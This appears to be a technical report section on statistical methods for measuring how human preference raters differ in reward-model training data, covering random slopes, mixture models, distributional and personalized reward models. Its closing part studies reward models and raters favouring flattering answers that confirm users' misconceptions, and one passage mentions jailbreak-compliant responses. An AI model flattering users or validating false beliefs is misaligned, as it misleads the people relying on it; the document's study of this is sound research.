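Rouder and Haaf warn that noise alone makes some people appear to show the opposite of the usual effect. Their example is the Stroop task, in which people name the color of a word's ink and take longer when the word spells a different color. The average delay is around 50 milliseconds. Even with 100 trials per condition, random variation gives each person's measured delay a standard error of about 28 milliseconds, so a few people will seem to respond faster to the mismatched words. Nine people did in one dataset, but after fitting a model that separates noise from true differences, Rouder and Haaf judged it likely that everyone was slower on the mismatched words.

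Preference labels are even noisier. Suppose each rater judges 25 pairs in which only one answer has a list, and every rater has a 60% chance of picking the list in each pair. About 15% of raters will pick it in 12 pairs or fewer and wrongly seem to prefer plain text.

A random-slope model corrects for this through shrinkage, which pulls each rater's estimate toward the population mean. The estimate for a rater is approximately:

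w × (slope from the rater's own labels) + (1 − w) × μ, where w = τ² / (τ² + s²)

Here *s* is the standard error of the rater's own slope, roughly 2/√n for *n* labels on pairs that differ in the feature. In a population with a mean slope of 0.4 and a spread of 0.4, a rater who picked the list in 10 of 25 pairs has an own slope of −0.41 and an *s* of 0.4, so *w* is one half and the shrunken estimate is almost zero. If the rater had picked the list in 40 of 100 pairs, *w* would be 0.8 and the estimate −0.25. That would be enough evidence to say that the rater probably leans against lists.

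The same formula shows how many labels each rater must supply:

| Spread τ | Labels for the rater's own choices to get 50% of the weight | Labels for 80% of the weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 100 | 400 |
| 0.4 | 25 | 100 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 25 |

These figures are optimistic because each control uses up some of the information and lopsided choices provide less to begin with. Psychologists have arrived at similar numbers. *Do Individual Effects Reflect Quantitative or Qualitative Differences in Cognition?* cites Rouder and Haaf's rule of thumb of at least 100 trials per condition, then reports a simulation in which moderate to high noise raised the requirement to 200.

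Estimating the spread for a whole population takes fewer labels from each person if there are enough people. Moineddin, Matheson and Glazier (2007), in *A simulation study of sample size for multilevel logistic regression models*, generated data with a known spread and checked whether the regression recovered it. With 30 groups of five observations, equivalent to 30 raters with five labels each, the regression overestimated the spread by about 55%. In 24% to 44% of those simulations, the fitting procedure reached no answer. With 100 groups of five, the overestimate was below 10%, and with 50 groups of 50, the estimate was 3% to 4% too low.

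Moineddin and colleagues recommend at least 50 groups of 50. The true spread between their groups was 1, which is very wide for a preference dataset, and a narrower spread is harder to measure. The direction of the error also matters for an audit, because a project with a handful of labels from each of a few dozen people is likely to exaggerate how much those people differ.

### Lists against paragraphs

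Community Alignment is one of the few public datasets with enough labels per person for this analysis. Zhang and colleagues, who built it, collected a median of 67 comparisons per rater, versus 19 in PRISM. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) fitted random slopes to the English-language part of the dataset, after removing questions with objectively correct answers.

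The researchers derive the features from the answers rather than choosing them in advance. They convert each answer into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one answer's embedding from the other's. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, then learns to reconstruct these differences from 32 features, using only about four for any one pair. This limit makes each feature more likely to capture one recognizable contrast. A language model is given five pairs with high values of a feature and describes what distinguishes the answers. A second model applies that description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers keep the feature only if the second model's judgments correlate with the feature's values.

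The method can find only contrasts that the dataset contains. PRISM's answers came from 21 language models and differed mostly in style, tone and willingness to engage. Community Alignment's answers came from one model that the researchers had asked for diverse values, so they differed more in substance. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis et al., 2025) offers an alternative that uses a language model to propose the principles behind people's choices. Movva and colleagues compared ten features per method on each of five datasets and found that 43 of their method's 50 features predicted the choices, compared with 28 of 50 for the alternative. They also found that the alternative tended to produce broader principles, so an analyst could reasonably run both.

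Raters differed most on the use of paragraphs instead of a bulleted list. Raters' slopes for this feature had a spread of 0.42, while the next largest spread for any feature was 0.22. Most raters disliked paragraphs, but the model estimated that 18% preferred them.

The spread and the 18% together determine the mean. In a normal distribution, 18% of values lie more than 0.915 standard deviations above the mean. If 18% of the slopes are above zero, then zero lies 0.915 × 0.42 = 0.38 above the mean, so the mean is about −0.38. Movva and colleagues report an estimate of −0.37.

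These slopes are per standard deviation of the feature. When two answers are otherwise equal, a typical rater picks the one that is a standard deviation further toward paragraphs 41% of the time. That rises to 51% for a rater one spread above the mean and falls to 31% for a rater one spread below. The raters have a strong shared preference for lists but also differ a good deal, so looking at only the mean or only the spread would be misleading.

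The share of raters on the minority side is a poor measure of heterogeneity by itself, as a few more of the features show. The last column follows from the mean and the spread, on the assumption that slopes are normally distributed:

| Feature | Mean | Spread | Raters on the minority side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraphs instead of a list | −0.37 | 0.42 | 19% |
| Prose instead of an outline or letter template | −0.25 | 0.22 | 13% |
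| Practical suggestions instead of ethical or systemic critique | 0.39 | 0.22 | 4% |
| Emphasis on environmental sustainability | −0.28 | 0.22 | 10% |
| No discussion of food or cooking | 0.02 | 0.07 | 39% |

(The 19% in the first row differs from the published 18% because the mean and spread are rounded.) Food has by far the largest minority, even though raters barely differ about it. Almost all of them are close to indifferent, so a trivial difference puts a rater on one side or the other.

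The 18% for paragraphs needs similar care because it includes people whose slope is only just above zero. By the same calculation, only about 9% of raters have a slope above 0.2, which corresponds to choosing the answer with more paragraphs at least 55% of the time. The figure also depends on the normal curve, which always puts some raters on the opposite side of zero from the average, even if no such raters exist. Rouder and Haaf address this by fitting a second model that forces every slope to have the same sign and seeing which of the two fits better. A simpler check is to use half of each rater's labels to pick out those who seem to prefer paragraphs, and then see whether they also choose paragraphs in the other half.

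### Do raters differ about length?

These results don't measure how much raters differ over length, since Movva and colleagues controlled for the difference in word count before measuring anything else. This gap matters because length was the most common cause of disagreement in Zhang and colleagues' coding.

Chen and colleagues used ratings from 1,396 people in PRISM to estimate each person's slope for length, meaning how much their ratings rose as answers got longer. They divided each rating by how much that person's ratings usually varied within a conversation. On this scale, one standard deviation of extra length raised a rating by 0.23 on average, and the slopes had a standard deviation of 0.17 across people. If the slopes follow a normal distribution, about 9% of participants preferred shorter answers. PRISM's answers are short by design, so people may well differ more over the length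 of ordinary chatbot answers.

The evidence that these differences are stable depends on the statistical model. Chen and colleagues simulated data in which people had no lasting differences, and the test statistic for length never rose above 8, compared with 103 in the real data. A second method with fewer assumptions was too imprecise to rule out a spread of zero. For most features, the slopes varied at least as much between conversations as between people.

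Even if the differences are real, the data are too sparse to identify each rater's preferences. Chen and colleagues divided each person's conversations into random halves and estimated a slope for each feature from each half. The two estimates had an average correlation of 0.021. When the researchers simulated people with stable differences of the estimated size, the correlation for length was still only 0.044, because a median of six conversations per person is far too few. A near-zero correlation between halves is therefore weak evidence against stable tastes when each rater has little data.

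The population spread is enough for an audit that only measures how much raters differ. A developer who wants to give each person answers of the right length needs the individual estimates, but adding individual slopes to a model that predicted 65.8% of PRISM choices correctly lowered its accuracy by 0.02 percentage points.

### Experts and crowdworkers

A project can compare groups of raters it recruited differently, such as MultiPref's experts and crowdworkers, instead of comparing individuals. *Whose Gold?* found that these two groups chose opposite winners on 9.2% of the pairs where each group was unanimous. The groups differed on 23.6% of those pairs if pairs that only one group called a tie also count. By comparison, the two experts rating a pair disagreed on 50.1% of all pairs.

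The 9.2% could arise even if experts and ordinary people had the same preferences. Suppose all raters, expert or not, have the same favorite in each pair and pick it 80% of the time. With two raters per group, each group unanimously picks the favorite on 64% of pairs and the other answer on 4%. Both groups are then unanimous on 46% of pairs, including 5% where they pick opposite answers. They therefore disagree on 11% of the pairs where both are unanimous, slightly more than the actual 9.2%.

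A better test compares agreement within the groups to agreement between them. On any pair, let *e* be the chance that an expert picks A and *k* the chance that a crowdworker does. If there are no ties:

average agreement within groups − agreement between groups = (e − k)²

Suppose experts pick A 70% of the time and crowdworkers pick it 50% of the time. Two experts then agree 58% of the time and two crowdworkers 50%, so agreement within groups averages 54%. An expert and a crowdworker agree 50% of the time, which is 4 points lower. This gap is the square of the 20-point difference in how often the groups pick A (0.2² = 0.04). If the groups don't differ, the gap is zero no matter how inconsistent the raters are. MultiPref has the labels for this test, which doesn't require anyone to judge a pair twice.

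*Whose Gold?* offers one hint that the groups do differ. All three language models it tested as judges matched the crowdworkers' majority more often than the experts', by 4 to 7 percentage points. Crowdworkers may share some preferences with these models. But the same result would also appear if the experts' labels were less consistent, since noisy labels are harder for any judge to match.

Experts and crowdworkers ranked the six language models in MultiPref in the same order, even though they named opposite winners on 29.8% of all pairs under the tie-breaking rule that *Whose Gold?* used for its ranking. We can infer very little about the individual labels from the matching rankings, because a ranking depends on averages. Each model appears in roughly 3,500 comparisons. If the two groups name opposite winners on 300 of them, with experts preferring the model in 150 and crowdworkers preferring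 it in the other 150, its win rate is the same in both groups.

Luck also helped keep the ranking the same when crowdworkers replaced experts. The switch moved the models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 points, and two models were only 0.8 points apart. When the author resampled the pairs, at least one model changed places 28% of the time. With ten models spread over the same range of win rates, this would happen 86% of the time. A stable leaderboard is therefore poor evidence that the individual labels are reliable enough to train a reward model.

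### Differences that belong to something else

When raters write their own prompts, as in PRISM, a difference in prompts can look like a difference in taste. PRISM's participants gave more weight to length when the prompt was long, so someone who habitually writes long prompts would seem to have a lasting taste for long answers. Chen and colleagues checked this by letting the effect of length vary with prompt length and conversation type, and the spread between people stayed at 0.17. That is reassuring for length, but the check covers only the prompt properties the analyst thought to measure. Community Alignment allows a stronger check, because an analyst can estimate slopes on its shared prompts alone and see whether the spread remains.

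Demographic averages are a poor substitute for individual slopes. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) reports that a language model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 places for groups by political affiliation and 1.3 by ethnicity. But raters can vary much more within age groups than the groups differ on average. Suppose younger raters have an average slope of 0.5 for lists and older raters 0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.8 inside each group. If the groups are the same size, age accounts for only 6% of the variance in slopes, and many older raters like lists more than the average younger rater does.

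The ecological fallacy is treating a group's average as a fact about its members. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023) reports that giving a model raters' sociodemographic attributes did not significantly improve its predictions of each rater's toxicity labels. In PRISM, adding demographics and experience with language models lowered accuracy by 0.55 percentage points. There are good reasons to hire a demographically balanced panel, but a project that does so can't assume that it has measured the variety of tastes, or that raters with the same profile agree.

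Testing many features at once makes false discoveries likely. If raters are identical on all 32 of a dataset's features and the analyst tests each one at the usual 5% level, there is about an 80% chance that at least one will appear to differ between them. Holm's correction guards against this by requiring the smallest of the 32 p-values to be below 0.05/32, the next below 0.05/31, and so on. When Chen and colleagues applied it to their 12 features, the number with significant differences between people fell from six to five, and length was still among them.

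Even after the correction, the largest of many estimates is usually too large, because chance helped make it the largest. Movva and colleagues addressed this by estimating the spreads again on two separate halves of the raters, and features that divided one half tended to divide the other. An analyst can also shuffle the rater codes among labels on similar prompts and fit the model again. Shuffling removes any link between raters and their preferences, so any spread that remains is noise. The original estimate is evidence that raters differ only if it is clearly larger than this remaining spread.

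## Fitting models with several kinds of rater

Random slopes place raters along a continuum. A mixture model instead assumes a few types of rater, each with its own scores, and uses people's choices to estimate how common each type is and which raters belong to it. If half the raters want lists, half want paragraphs and almost nobody is in between, a mixture describes them better than an average and a spread do. But the fitting procedure returns as many types as the analyst specifies, even if the raters don't fall into that many types.

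With two types, the chance that a randomly chosen rater prefers A to B is:

P(A beats B) = w / (1 + e^−(r₁A − r₁B)) + (1 − w) / (1 + e^−(r₂A − r₂B))

Here *w* is the share of raters of the first type, r₁ is that type's scores, and r₂ is the other type's. Each half of the formula is an ordinary Bradley-Terry model.

### Expectation-maximization

If we knew each rater's type, we could fit a separate reward model to each group. If we had the two reward models, we could work out each rater's probable type. Expectation-maximization (EM) starts with neither and alternates between the two problems:

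1. Choose starting values for *w* and both sets of scores, often at random.
2. For each rater, calculate the probability of belonging to each type, given the rater's choices and the current scores. This is the expectation step.
3. Refit each type's scores to all the labels, weighting each label by the probability that its rater belongs to that type. Set *w* to the average probability of belonging to the first type. This is the maximization step.
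4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the fit stops improving.

Suppose the first type picks the longer answer 80% of the time, the second type picks it 30% of the time, and the two are equally common. A rater who has given one label and picked the longer answer belongs to the first type with probability 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.3) = 73%. If the rater has given ten labels and picked the longer answer in eight of them, the probability is:

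0.8⁸ × 0.2² / (0.8⁸ × 0.2² + 0.3⁸ × 0.7²) = 99.5%

Four raters with ten labels each are enough to show a full round of the algorithm:

| Times the rater picked the longer answer | Probability of the first type |
|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 99.9% |
| 8 of 10 | 99.5% |
| 6 of 10 | 71% |
| 3 of 10 | 0.3% |

In the maximization step, the third rater's labels count 71% toward the first type and 29% toward the second. The first type's rate falls from 80% to 78%, the second's rises from 30% to 37%, and the first type's share rises from 50% to 68%. The next round starts from these values.

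Each round fits the training labels at least as well as the last, but the algorithm can stop at a local optimum instead of the best overall fit. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, describe the methods for fitting such mixtures as mostly empirical and list efficient algorithms with proven convergence as an open problem.

### Labels grouped by rater

The 99.5% depends on knowing that all ten labels came from one person. If the labels are pooled without rater codes, the algorithm has to process each one separately, and no single label can give a probability above 73% or below 22%. The pooled win rate of the longer answer is 55%, which a single type of rater with a 55% rate would also produce. More data doesn't help, as Shirali and colleagues proved for anonymous labels in general.

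Even two labels from each person aren't enough to recover the types. These two populations look the same until each rater has given a third label:

| | Half of raters at 80%, half at 30% | Four fifths at 67.5%, one fifth at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| One label: picks the longer answer | 55% | 55% |
| Two labels: picks it both times | 36.5% | 36.5% |
| Three labels: picks it exactly twice | 29% | 36% |

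The analyst has three unknowns: the two rates and the share of raters in the first type. Two labels per rater give only two independent figures, so estimating all three unknowns takes a third label. Two labels are still enough to measure how much raters vary, since the variance is 0.0625 in both populations.

### Mixtures that pairwise choices cannot reveal

A model is identifiable if only one set of parameter values could have produced the observed probabilities. Otherwise, several sets of values would fit equally well even with infinite data.

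*On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example that works with three answers, A, B and C. In one population, half the raters like both A and B, and the other half dislike both. In another, half like A and dislike B, and the other half have the opposite tastes. Everyone is neutral about C. Suppose raters choose an answer they like over C 75% of the time, and one they dislike 25% of the time. The votes on every pair then split 50–50 in both populations, so pooled votes can't distinguish them from each other, or from a population in which nobody has any preference.

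Rater codes solve this case because they link the choices made by the same person. The same person picks both A over C and B over C 31% of the time in the first population but 19% in the second.

Such cases are rare in a mathematical sense. The same paper proves that a mixture of two Bradley-Terry types is generically identifiable if there are at least five items and the win rate of every pair is known. "Generically" means that the exceptions have measure zero, so drawing the scores and the share at random from a continuous range would have zero probability of producing such a case. The order of the two types remains arbitrary, because swapping their labels doesn't change the win rates.

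Four items are too few because they give more unknowns than pairs. Only differences in score matter, so each of the two types has three free scores, and the share brings the total to seven unknowns. Four items form only six pairs. With five items, there are nine unknowns and ten pairs.

The theorem assumes the analyst knows the exact win rates, and it covers only two types. With a finite dataset, a mixture that is close to an unrecoverable one can be almost as hard to fit.

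The theorem also gives no guarantee for neural reward models. Preference datasets seldom contain five answers to the same prompt with every pair compared, and many prompts have only two answers. Fang and colleagues note that an ordinary reward model can handle these disconnected comparisons because it applies one scoring function to every prompt. A mixture of neural reward models also relies on sharing scoring functions across prompts, but the theorem doesn't show that this is enough to separate the types. If the network is flexible enough to fit any win rate, a model with one, two or ten types can explain a pair on which the longer answer wins 55% of the time.

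### Choosing the number of types

More types always fit the training labels at least as well, so the choice has to rest on other evidence.

The most direct test is to predict held-out labels from the same raters. The analyst fits mixtures with one, two, three and more types to about 80% of each person's labels, infers each rater's probable type from those labels alone, and predicts the rest. The held-out labels should come from different prompts, or the model may do well by memorizing particular answers. In the example where the two types prefer the longer answer 80% and 30% of the time, a single-type model always predicts the longer answer and is right 55% of the time. A model given each rater's type predicts the longer answer for the first type and the shorter for the second, and is right 75% of the time.

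However, accuracy can miss real types of rater. If one type picks the longer answer 90% of the time and the other 60%, the best prediction for both is "longer", so accuracy is 75% whether or not the model includes the types. Including them lowers log loss, the average of −ln(probability given to the actual choice), from 0.56 to 0.50. Analysts should therefore compare models on log loss as well as accuracy.

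The next check is whether the algorithm finds the same types from a new random start. An analyst can run it 20 times and compare the runs that fit about equally well. The type numbers will differ between runs, so the comparison has to use pairs of raters. If two raters share a type in some of those runs but not in others, the data don't determine whether they belong to the same type.

A mixture should also predict held-out labels better than a random-slope model, in which raters vary continuously. Suppose raters' slopes for length follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.8. A two-type mixture can match that mean and standard deviation by placing half the raters at +0.8 and half at −0.8. The fitted model would then have one group that picks the longer answer 69% of the time and another that picks it 31% of the time, even though most raters have other slopes,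 many of them near zero. If the random-slope model predicts the held-out labels just as well, the types only divide up a continuum.

### What a cluster may really be

A cluster can pass all three checks without representing a taste, because careless raters also choose in their own stable, predictable way.

To check for this, an analyst can add a careless type whose scores are fixed at zero, so that it picks each answer 50% of the time. In the two-type example, a rater who picked the longer answer in five of ten pairs has an 80% chance of belonging to the second type, which prefers short answers. If the analyst adds the careless type and all three types are equally common, the same rater has a 66% chance of being careless and only a 27% chance of belonging to the second type. Modeling a person who clicks the first answer every time requires another type, with a score only for position.

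A careless rater and an attentive rater who doesn't care about length would both pick the longer answer about half the time. Telling them apart requires labels on some pairs with a clearly better answer, which an attentive rater will choose nearly every time and a careless one half the time.

Clusters can also come from differences in the raters' prompts. Suppose everybody picks the longer answer 80% of the time for coding questions and 30% of the time for small talk. If some raters write only coding questions and others only make small talk, the algorithm will find two types of rater with those rates. If the raters had no shared or randomly assigned prompts, the analyst can at least compare the topics in each cluster.

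The third possibility is a single group with two levels of noise. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* writes the chance of choosing A over B as the logistic function of (r_A − r_B) / q, where *q* is the amount of noise, so choices reveal only the ratio of the difference in score to the noise. An example with two features shows how to look for this:

| | Picks the longer answer | Picks the more accurate answer |
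|---|---|---|
| First type | 80% | 90% |
| Second type, same taste with twice the noise | 67% | 75% |
| Second type, different taste | 67% | 90% |

In the second row, the second type's log-odds are half the first type's for both features. Separate reward models for the two types would rank every answer in the same order, so training both would be a waste. In the third row, the second type cares less about length but just as much about accuracy, and a single noise level can't produce that pattern.

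### Reward models that predict a spread

Some reward models represent disagreement without sorting raters into types. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, introduced models that predict a distribution of scores for each answer. In their mean-and-variance version, the model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the chance that A wins is:

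P(A beats B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An answer whose scores vary widely wins closer to half of its comparisons than you would expect from its mean score alone. The Bradley-Terry model can be derived in a similar way, with the same amount of noise for every answer. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) shows that Bradley-Terry is a special case of a more general model with score distributions.

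Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the idea on HH-RLHF, whose raters judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. Their model wasn't given the instruction for each pair, but it predicted wide spreads for answers on which the two goals conflicted. Penalizing answers with wide spreads also made the model much less likely to prefer responses that complied with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training. The experiment shows that a predicted spread can reveal a conflict between two sets of instructions, but not that it can reveal different types of people.

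A choice between two answers says little about the spread. A lead of 2 with a combined standard deviation of 2 gives the same 84% win rate as a lead of 1 with a standard deviation of 1. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues therefore trained their model on how strongly each rater preferred the winner, and on ties. Their model treats a difference in score of less than 0.5 as a tie, 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference and anything larger as a significant one. It learns to match the whole distribution of raters' labels for a pair. If A's mean is 0.5 higher than B's, the spread changes the expected labels a great deal:

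| Label | Standard deviation of the difference 0.5 | Standard deviation of the difference 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A significantly better | 2% | 25% |
| A slightly better | 48% | 25% |
| Tie | 48% | 25% |
| B slightly better | 2% | 16% |
| B significantly better | 0% | 9% |

The training method also accounts for how raters tend to give similar scores to similar answers. The original version treats the two scores as independent and ignores ties and strengths.

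Zhang and colleagues first checked whether ordinary reward models score two answers closer together when people disagree. They trained models with 8 billion parameters and tested them on 500 held-out pairs from each of MultiPref and HelpSteer2. In one model, trained to predict HelpSteer2's ratings from 1 to 5, the scores for the two answers differed almost as much when raters were divided (1.22 on average) as when they agreed on a winner (1.57). The average difference was 1.34 when raters strongly preferred opposite answers. Scores weren't always close when raters agreed on a tie either. On MultiPref pairs that most raters had called ties, a large Skywork reward model gave the higher-scoring answer an average 76% chance of winning.

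The second test was whether the models could identify the pairs of answers on which raters had strong opposite preferences. It used AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen pair with such a split gets a higher disagreement score than a randomly chosen pair on which raters agreed. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For ordinary reward models, a smaller difference between the two answers' scores counted as a sign of disagreement.

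| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 65.1% | 0.49 | – | – |
| Nemotron, 70 billion parameters | 63.8% | 0.40 | – | – |
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.46 | 68.3% | 0.48 |
| Bradley-Terry, all labels | 64.8% | 0.44 | 67.8% | 0.49 |
| Mean and variance, original training | 53.3% | 0.55 | 57.4% | 0.57 |
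| Mean and variance, new training | 66.4% | 0.62 | 68.4% | 0.58 |
| Distribution over ratings from 1 to 5 | – | – | 65.9% | 0.65 |

All the ordinary reward models were no better than chance at detecting when raters were divided, with AUROCs of 0.40 to 0.49. This may be because their scores are also close when raters agree on a tie, so a small difference in scores is a poor sign of division. The new distributional models reached 0.58 to 0.65, and the mean-and-variance version did so without losing accuracy. Models trained with the original method also detected some division but were much worse at predicting which answer people preferred.

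An AUROC of 0.62 is still too low to sort individual pairs reliably. Part of the shortfall may come from the labels themselves, because three to five votes can split or agree by chance, which no model can predict. Such a model may be more useful for choosing which examples people should look at. Zhang and colleagues used the ratings model to rank the prompts in WildBench, a benchmark for chatbots, by how divisive they were likely to be, and read the top 50. In 21 of them, some answers complied with the request and others refused. They didn't read a comparison set of ordinary prompts, so it isn't clear how much the ranking helped.

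A predicted spread doesn't show where the disagreement comes from. Siththaranjan and colleagues use one term, hidden context, for anything that affects a choice but isn't an input to the reward model, including differences between raters, random errors and mixed instructions. Populations that produce the same votes for different reasons get the same predicted spread, so finding the cause still requires repeated items and rater codes.

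### Do personalized reward models predict real raters better?

A personalized reward model gives each rater their own scores, so it offers a practical test of whether differences between raters are large enough to matter. The main designs differ in how they represent a person:

- Variational preference learning (VPL) has a network read some of a rater's past choices and summarize them as a list of numbers, which the reward model then takes as an extra input.
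- PAL, short for pluralistic alignment, describes each rater as a blend of a few prototypes.
- LoRe, from Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, learns a small set of basic reward functions and gives each rater a set of weights on them. The weights can't be negative and must add up to one.
- MiCRo, from Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, is a mixture of Bradley-Terry models in which the prompt determines how much each type counts.
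- Reward Basis Decomposition, from Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, splits each rater's weights into a part that everyone shares and a personal deviation, which can be negative.

The table shows how many percentage points of held-out accuracy each method gained over a single reward model fitted to the same kind of labels. The figures for VPL, PAL and LoRe all come from experiments by Bose and colleagues.

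| Method | Simulated differences | Real raters |
|---|---|---|
| VPL | +0.1 | −0.6 on Reddit summaries, −1.1 on PRISM |
| PAL | −0.7 | +0.4 on Reddit summaries, +2.4 on PRISM |
| LoRe | +7.4 | +2.8 on Reddit summaries, +8.5 on PRISM, before a correction |
| MiCRo | +2.0 on HelpSteer2, +16.2 on RPR | Not tested on individual raters |
| Reward Basis Decomposition | +38.9 | −0.1 on Community Alignment, about 0 on PRISM |

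The simulated differences were often extreme. In the first three rows, each simulated rater was a blend of ten existing reward models. The table uses the most diverse setting, in which nearly every rater followed just one of those models. For the last row, the researchers invented 60 people with different tastes and gave them opposite preferences on 37% of the distinct pairs of answers. A single reward model could hardly do better than chance on those pairs.

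The "types" in MiCRo are criteria for judging answers, such as correctness and verbosity, rather than groups of people. Shen and colleagues mixed together comparisons made on different criteria, so an answer could win on one and lose on another. MiCRo then learned to apply the right criterion with the help of a text description, using 50 labeled examples for each. This shows that a mixture can separate known criteria, but the researchers acknowledge that their setting is partly synthetic. They also found that accuracy stayed fairly stable as they added types, so they could not have determined the number of types from accuracy alone.

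LoRe's reported gain of 8.5 points on PRISM, which would be the best evidence that personalization helps with real people, is unreliable. Eldagla and colleagues could not reproduce the published accuracies. They report, citing correspondence with LoRe's developers, that a bug in the released data processing had affected those accuracies. The VPL and PAL figures come from the same experiments and may share the problem. On corrected data from Community Alignment, LoRe scored 3.2 points below the off-the-shelf reward model it started from. It had memorized its training data, with an accuracy of 99.5% on training pairs and 61% on new ones.

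Reward Basis Decomposition did better, scoring 3 points above the off-the-shelf model. But accuracy stayed the same when the researchers removed every personal deviation and kept only the shared part, so the whole gain came from fitting the model to this population. A personalized model can therefore outperform an off-the-shelf reward model even if the personalization contributes nothing.

The researchers checked several ways they might have missed a real effect. Accuracy did not improve for raters with at least 250 labeled pairs, or when the penalty on personal deviations was removed. For new raters, learning a deviation from five pairs lowered accuracy by 1.2 points. When the researchers added an artificial preference to PRISM's data, the method found it and accuracy rose from 54% to 83%, so there was enough data to detect a strong preference. They note that this doesn't rule out weaker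 preferences or ones that take a different form.

This result is compatible with the random slopes for Community Alignment, where raters clearly differed over lists and paragraphs, because those differences would add little accuracy. With a mean slope of −0.37 and a spread of 0.42, using every rater's exact slope would raise accuracy by only about 2 percentage points on pairs that differ by one standard deviation in that feature and in nothing else. The gain would usually be smaller on ordinary pairs, which differ in many other ways, and the model has to estimate the slopes from noisy labels. In addition, Eldagla and colleagues measured accuracy but not log loss, so they could have missed differences that change how often a rater picks the answer they usually prefer without changing which answer that is.

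Personalization has a better chance of helping on benchmarks that select for disagreement. Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) built one in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*. They used data from real users of Chatbot Arena and PRISM, keeping prompts that seemed open to personal taste and response pairs on which five LLM judges disagreed. VPL, PAL and an older method, group preference optimization, mostly scored between 54% and 61%, where 50% is chance. SynthesizeMe has a language model write a short description of a user from earlier choices, then gives it to an LLM judge together with some of those choices. With an 8-billion-parameter judge, accuracy rose from 53.7% to 61.6% for Chatbot Arena users and from 52.8% to 55.2% for PRISM users. The margins of error on the Chatbot Arena figures are wide, about 4 points each. Adding the descriptions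 to a reward model already trained on this kind of data helped only slightly.

*P-GenRM* (2026), a later personalized reward model that writes an evaluation before scoring, uses the same benchmark. Its results therefore also apply to users and pairs selected for disagreement, not to ordinary preference data.

Other recent tests use real users but still simulate their choices. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) compares six personalized reward models, including VPL, PAL and LoRe, on text from recurring users. It treats the answer that shares more wording with the user's own text as the preferred one. VPL was the strongest of the methods that represent users by a set of numbers, but similar wording is a poor substitute for a choice, since people may not want a chatbot to write the way they do.

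In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), reward models trained on outsiders' ratings of personalized answers reached a rank correlation of only about 0.3 with those ratings, and the raters, though trained, agreed only moderately with one another. The paper suggests that the person receiving the answer should ideally judge it.

A team that knows which rater gave each label can run a simple test before committing to personalization. It fits one shared model and one personalized model to the same labels, then predicts each rater's held-out choices with the shared model, with that rater's own fitted terms, and with the terms of another rater chosen at random. In the simulated data of Eldagla and colleagues, a rater's own terms beat another rater's by 40 points. On PRISM and Community Alignment, the other rater's terms worked just as well.

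## Flattery and hedging: preferences that raters share

If raters share a liking for flattery and the reward model reproduces it accurately, none of the tests described so far will detect a problem. The model excess is zero, the raters barely differ and the labels are stable, yet a chatbot trained with the reward model will learn to confirm users' misconceptions.

Projects often judge labels by whether raters agree with one another. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* points out that this can't remove a bias the raters share. Finding such a bias requires a standard that doesn't depend on the raters' choices, such as factual accuracy.

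*From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) treats flattery as a case of label bias, where the recorded labels differ systematically from what the developer wants to optimize. The paper compares it to using healthcare spending as a stand-in for medical need, which led to racial disparities in who received care. Predicting raters' choices more accurately does not solve the problem of flattery, just as predicting spending more accurately would not have solved the problem of those disparities.

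### Do raters reward agreement?

The early evidence comes from Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in 15,000 HH-RLHF pairs on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or closer to the user's views. A regression on these features correctly predicted 71.3% of the raters' held-out choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features. However, no feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and raters also favored truthful answers.

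For each of 266 misconceptions in their other experiment, the researchers prepared a persuasive answer that agreed with the user, a short correction, and a correction with an explanation. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the agreeing answer above the short correction 95% of the time. That figure doesn't separate a preference for agreement from a preference for detail, because the short correction gave no explanation. The explained correction usually scored higher than the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer scored higher 45% of the time.

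Crowdworkers also usually chose the explained correction, but did so less often as the misconceptions got harder. As far as the researchers knew, the crowdworkers did not hold the misconceptions, and they couldn't look anything up. Each answer that agreed with a misconception was the one a reward model scored highest out of 4,096 attempts. Some crowdworkers who chose these answers may therefore have been fooled by a good argument, which is different from liking flattery.

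Newer evidence suggests that the lean is modest and depends on what the user has claimed. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, had a language model grade answers on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. It also judged whether each user's claim was valid. The table shows how often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one, minus how often it was the less agreeable one, in percentage points:

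| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

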